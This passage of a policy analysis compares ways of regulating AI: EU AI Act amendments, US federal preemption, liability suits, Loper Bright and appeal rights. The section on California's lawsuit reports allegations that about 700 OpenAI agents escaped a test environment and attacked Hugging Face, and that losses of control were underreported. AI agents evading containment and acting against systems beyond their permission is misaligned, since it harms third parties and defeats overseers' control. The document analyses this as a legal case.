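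Competition is another reason to doubt that companies will take enough care on their own. Trout describes a race for market share in which a company pays for safety research immediately, while its rivals share many of the benefits. Suppose two developers would each lose €10 million in sales by testing for another month while the other released its model. Each might prefer that both wait, but neither will wait alone. If a rule binds both, neither loses sales to the other by being careful. They could still lose sales to a foreign competitor outside the law's reach, which is why supporters of strict rules also tend to want international agreements.

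### The case for flexible rules

Rules written in advance can miss the most important development. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and included no specific duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues more generally that even sophisticated lists of risks can't reliably predict harms that appear only once people use a system. It calls for more attention to what the law does after harm occurs.

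Weak tests strengthen this argument, because a system that passes a poor test may get more trust than it deserves. But weak tests also make it harder for courts to assign blame, since a judge will struggle to decide whether a company should have known about a risk that experts couldn't measure before release.

This uncertainty also means that liability isn't always the easier regime for companies. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models courts that make mistakes, so even a careful company may lose a lawsuit, and some useful products never reach the market. The paper proposes setting safety standards in advance and reducing penalties for companies that comply, or in some situations removing their liability altogether. This approach is attractive where a standard measures safety well, but it would serve the public poorly if a company could escape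 liability for a biased tool by showing that it had followed a procedural standard such as EN 18286.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A €200,000 quality management system costs 10% of a year's revenue for a company with €2 million in sales and 0.02% for one with €1 billion. Exempting small companies or giving them lighter duties would reduce that burden. But as the worked example shows, a company with few assets has the least to lose from a lawsuit, so an exemption removes regulation where liability is weakest. Lighter paperwork for small firms is easier to defend than weaker controls.

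Regulation can also help large companies by driving out their competitors, even if nobody plans it. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors within a week of the EU's data protection law taking effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, probably because they trusted the larger ones to comply, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

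David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic's proposals is more serious, because it implies that incumbents shape the rules to get this result. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. In AI, the closed standards committees and the secret White House framework give incumbents opportunities to shape the rules.

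Yet capture can make rules weaker as well as stricter. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked the EU to delay the high-risk duties until a year after the standards were ready, according to Niestadt, and CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, also supported a delay. If large companies always gained from strict rules, their associations would not lobby to postpone them. Boeing's influence over its own certification also weakened the checks on the 737 MAX. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to publish drafts, disclose who wrote them and keep assessors independent, but it doesn't settle whether the requirements themselves should be looser.

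### What California's lawsuit can and can't do

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. A public interest law non-profit had already filed its own suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

The state's case relies on two general laws that don't mention AI, one prohibiting unfair and deceptive business practices and one letting the state act against a public nuisance. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and ran them in a flawed test environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and allegedly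 learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

A suit of this kind has advantages over a rule written in advance. California didn't need to predict that hundreds of agents would break out of a test, or to pass a new statute once they had. A suit can also bring out information that a company hasn't made public. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

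Even so, the state struggled to get this information. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A court can now order the company to hand over more, but that may take months, and the models will have changed by then. An inspector with a legal right of access before the tests could have asked about monitoring while there was still time to improve it.

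The total penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that California wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading safety promise, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

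Having to pay ordinary compensation would have been a weak deterrent here. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services. The damage was small compared with what 700 capable agents might have done, and a company that is liable only for actual harm pays little for a near miss. Regulators can act on near misses, as aviation authorities do, and so can an attorney general who seeks a court order instead of damages.

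The court order California is seeking may matter most. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices. Such an order doesn't depend on OpenAI's assets or on counting violations, and it could require better isolation and monitoring before future tests. The judge would in effect write an ex ante requirement for one company, with evidence from both sides but no staff of AI engineers to check that it worked.

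OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is no defence if OpenAI broke the law, but an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. Each could keep running similar tests until California sued it too or lawmakers wrote a rule for everyone.

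## Who settles the compromise: legislatures, regulators, states and courts

Even a rule that binds every developer leaves some discretion to the people who apply it. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of hiring software to be "acceptable", so the provider decides how large a gap between its results for men and women to accept. California's three-hour reminder rule leaves chatbot operators almost no discretion, because the legislature set the interval itself.

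Anyone with discretion over these controls can be judged by whether their decisions are public, whether the people affected can appeal to another body, and whether anyone can reverse the decisions. A decision can meet one of these tests and not another. The Commerce Department reversed its export controls on Fable within 18 days but never published its criteria, while the AI Act is public but took eight months to amend.

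### How the EU reset its rules before they applied

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The standards were late, and many countries had not named their authorities. The Commission, Parliament and Council all wanted a postponement, but they disagreed about who should control the new start date, whether providers should still register exempt systems, and how far the Act should apply to products with their own safety laws (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

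| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | When standards or other aids are ready, with final dates as a backstop | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of exempt systems | Drop it | Keep a simpler version | Keep a simpler version | Simpler version |
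| Products with their own safety laws | Keep them under the Act | Keep them under the Act | Move them out of the Act's direct reach | Only machinery moves |

**Deadlines.** Under the Commission's plan, the rules for Annex III systems would have started six months after it confirmed that the aids were ready, and the rules for regulated products twelve months after. If it had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, hiring software would have had to comply by 1 July. The Commission would have chosen the date, and providers couldn't have known it in advance. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to link the dates to the standards, while the technology association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates took this discretion away from the Commission, but the rules may start before the standards exist.

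The EU's data protection authorities, a European doctors' organisation and civil society groups opposed the plan to drop registration, and Parliament and the Council restored it. Under the adopted Digital Omnibus, a provider must still state which condition exempts its system, but no longer has to register a summary of its reasons. An authority can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant will see only which condition the provider claims.

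The dispute over machinery nearly stopped the whole law. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains that one amendment would have taken every product law still under the Act's direct reach out of it, including the one on medical devices, so that manufacturers would have followed mainly their own sector's rules.

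The German engineering company Siemens called for an end to "double regulation", and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German executives that he would push to exempt industrial AI where possible. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, objected that the change would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". A manufacturer can waste money proving the same thing under two laws, but twelve versions of the same control would make it harder for an AI component maker to sell to several industries.

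Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported on 23 April that the member states had refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI. Talks collapsed five days later after 12 hours, according to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. None of the institutions wanted the original rules to start without standards, which would have happened if they had not agreed by August. They reached a deal on 7 May that moved only machinery, as Siemens and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML had asked, according to Reuters (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

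The seven controls will therefore not apply directly to AI such as a system that stops a factory robot when a worker comes too close. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and it has discretion over what counts as equivalent. If it is late, as it was with the guidelines on high-risk systems, these robots could operate without the new controls for a time.

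For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can set aside requirements that duplicate the product's own law only through delegated acts. Parliament can veto these acts, normally within three months. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the adopted law, instead refers to "implementing acts", which Parliament cannot veto.

### Objections to the new balance

The reactions Bracy collected in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* show that neither consumer groups nor industry groups were satisfied with the deal. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the return of registration but said the deal created "dangerous loopholes". It also worried that delegated acts could later weaken more safeguards. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery but wanted one for medical devices too. CCIA called the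 delay the "bare minimum".

No company had yet had to follow the high-risk rules, so lawmakers could not tell from experience whether the controls were too strict. They did know that the standards and authorities were late, which was a good reason to postpone the rules. Lawmakers also treated factory robots differently from lifts, which the delays did not justify. They made that change because of an argument about duplication, and the Commission had published no impact assessment to test it.

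Some products will also remain exempt after December 2027, because the rules do not cover older systems whose designs are unchanged. If a maker lawfully sells one copy before the rules start, later copies of the same type are exempt too. The postponement gives makers of hiring software 16 more months to make that first sale.

Lawmakers could change the balance again before the new dates. The Commission is reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws, and Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, told the IAPP that the laws still need "a major overhaul". A company that prepares early risks paying to meet duties that lawmakers later drop or delay.

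### Which state laws Congress might displace

The EU's AI Act already prevents member states from adding most requirements of their own, although they may give workers stronger protection. The United States is still debating whether states may add theirs. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. A president can ask Congress for such a law but can't normally override state laws by order alone.

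In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His order of 11 December used the means he already had. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The department still has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, but a lawsuit can have an effect before any ruling. The case the department joined in Colorado may have helped end that state's original AI Act.

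In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 proposed a much narrower freeze, which would last three years and cover only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that Representative Trahan's office expected the draft to displace. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains why other laws would be harder to classify. The last three rows of the table below apply the draft's wording to other examples.

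| State or city rule | Probable effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Displaced by a federal version, which state attorneys general could enforce |
| California's duty to publish summaries of training data | Displaced |
| New York City's bias audits | Unaffected, because they regulate use |
| California's three-hour chatbot reminder | Probably unaffected, because it regulates a service offered to the public |
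| A rule that chatbot models must learn during training to refuse certain requests | Unclear |

A court would have to decide the last case. It could uphold a guardrail built as an output filter but strike down the same guardrail built through refusal training, although users might not notice any difference.

The case for a single standard is strongest for model development, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly train 50 versions. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". For example, the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours. A federal ceiling would eliminate New York's rule. If the federal rule were a floor instead, developers would have to meet both deadlines, which in practice means the shorter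 one.

A ceiling is easier to defend if Congress keeps it up to date, but Congress has passed no general AI law so far. The three-year limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the draft had become law in June 2026, its freeze would have covered every model developers trained until June 2029.

The draft had opponents in both parties, including Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. According to PRIA, a website that summarises bills, states could not impose new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI and set conditions for their own purchases.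 In September, Senate negotiators were again considering a draft that would override state AI laws, Stan reported. Some of the bills under discussion in early December would instead set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place.

### The elections and the president

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Every bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators who led the September talks, will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair. The third, Democrat Amy Klobuchar, wants to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

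According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. Any law will therefore probably need support from both parties.

The obvious bargain would give Trump a single federal standard in return for binding safety rules. Democrats have more power to demand those rules than they had in June, but also less reason to give up state laws they like. A bill that sets a federal floor would let states keep those laws, but it wouldn't give Trump the single standard he asked for. Jung argued before the elections that preemption needs a bipartisan compromise, and that argument seems even stronger after them.

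Meanwhile, the states are deciding, with new laws in New York, Illinois and Colorado taking effect at the start of January, before Congress could pass anything. Some state rules also have national effects without any action by Congress. For example, when a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California's rules, people in other states can read it too.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

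If Congress passes a law, companies will dispute what it means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats, which the statute didn't clearly allow. Since the *Chevron* case of 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

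If a new statute let the Commerce Department block models that pose an "unreasonable risk", the department would still not have final authority over every question.

| Question | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Does "risk" include bad medical advice to thousands of people, or only catastrophes? | The court |
| Did the model help 20% of novices to complete a dangerous laboratory task? | Mostly the department, if it has adequate evidence |
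| Is 20% unreasonable? | Depends on whether Congress left that judgement to the department |

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion, either openly or through a flexible word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The phrase "unreasonable risk" might therefore give the department considerable freedom, but companies would argue that it doesn't, and the answer would be uncertain until a court ruled. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by stating that the department decides which risks are unreasonable and listing what it must consider.

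In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products under a statute on chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure, as the statute required. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. The court ruled against the agency even though *Chevron* was still in force, so the other conditions an AI statute sets for regulators may matter as much as the rules on deference.

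Judges would defer to the government less under Anthropic's draft bill than they do under *Loper Bright*, because they would not defer to the Commerce Department's test results either.

Court review also favours inaction, because officials are more likely to be sued for blocking a safe model than for allowing a dangerous one. A developer can sue if officials block its model. Someone who thinks officials should have blocked a model usually can't, because they must show a concrete injury and courts generally let agencies decide when to enforce a law.

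### Appeals in the EU

A provider can challenge a market surveillance authority's order in national courts. Before issuing the order, the authority must give the provider at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. If the case depends on what the AI Act means, the national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which has recently taken about a year and a half on average to answer. Notified bodies must also have an appeal procedure, so a company that makes face recognition software, for example, can contest a refused certificate.

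The AI Office has its own procedure for the AI systems it supervises. It must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, except for confidential and internal documents. The company can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and its findings of non-compliance, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Digital Omnibus does not impose this publication duty on national authorities.

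Only the EU's own courts can overturn the Office's decisions. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a company that has had to withdraw its product must keep it off the market during the appeal unless the court grants a temporary suspension.

People affected by an AI system have weaker rights. They can complain to an authority, but the AI Act doesn't expressly entitle them to a decision. Once the high-risk rules start, they can also ask a deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions about them. A person who challenges an AI Office decision in court normally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult when thousands of others are in the same position.

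These people may do better by suing under other laws. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a German woman who had been refused a loan asked a credit agency how it had calculated her score. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking of job applicants that recruiters almost always follow.

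### Who holds discretion

| Holder and decision | Is it public? | Who can appeal? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider: how much bias is acceptable | No | Nobody directly; people can complain or sue | Provider or market surveillance authority |
| Notified body: whether to certify | Result mostly, reasons rarely | Provider | Notified body; an authority can still order a recall |
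| AI Office: whether a system it supervises breaks the Act | Yes | The company | EU courts |
| Commission: delegated acts | Yes | Few people directly | Parliament or Council can veto it |
| FDA: whether to clear a device | Clearances yes, refusals usually no | The maker | FDA or a court |
| Commerce Department: export controls on a model | Criteria unpublished in June | The developer, on narrow grounds | Commerce Department or Congress |
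| White House: requests to delay a release | Only if somebody reveals them | Nobody, without a formal decision | White House |
| State legislature: duties for developers | Yes | Anyone the law injures, on constitutional or preemption grounds | Legislature, Congress or a court |

Decisions by elected legislatures are the easiest to find but often the slowest to correct. A provider, by contrast, can change its bias limit in an afternoon, but the people the limit affects may never learn what it was.

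### Three doubtful cases today

If an employer's hiring software shortlists 24% of men and 16% of women, an employer in the EU currently decides whether to keep using it, and a national court can later decide whether the result is unlawful discrimination. An applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can force the employer to justify the result, but few applicants could get the figures. From December 2027, the software's provider will also have to judge whether the gap is acceptable, and a market surveillance authority will be able to disagree.

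In the US, the employer also decides first and a court may decide later. New York City's auditor calculates the ratio of 0.67 but doesn't decide whether it is acceptable. The president also has discretion over enforcement, and in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage one group. The statute didn't change, and applicants can still sue, but they are now less likely to get help from a federal agency.

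The maker of the diagnostic scan-reading software wants to support a fourth type of scanner. In both the EU and the US, the company first decides whether the change is significant enough to need review. If so, a notified body in the EU or the FDA in the US decides whether to approve it. If not, a national authority in the EU or the FDA in the US can later disagree and take action against the product. In the US, the change needs no new review if the company already has an approved change plan that names the scanner.

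If a developer wants to release a frontier model in the EU but an outside reviewer says the evidence is too weak to rule out misalignment, the developer decides whether to go ahead. The AI Office can then investigate and, if it finds a serious risk, require changes or a withdrawal. The EU's courts can review that decision.

In the US, the developer also decides, and no federal agency has general responsibility for judging whether the risk is acceptable. California's attorney general could act if the release violated the developer's own framework. The White House could ask the company to wait, or the Commerce Department could use export controls again. Neither has said publicly how weak the evidence would have to be for it to intervene.
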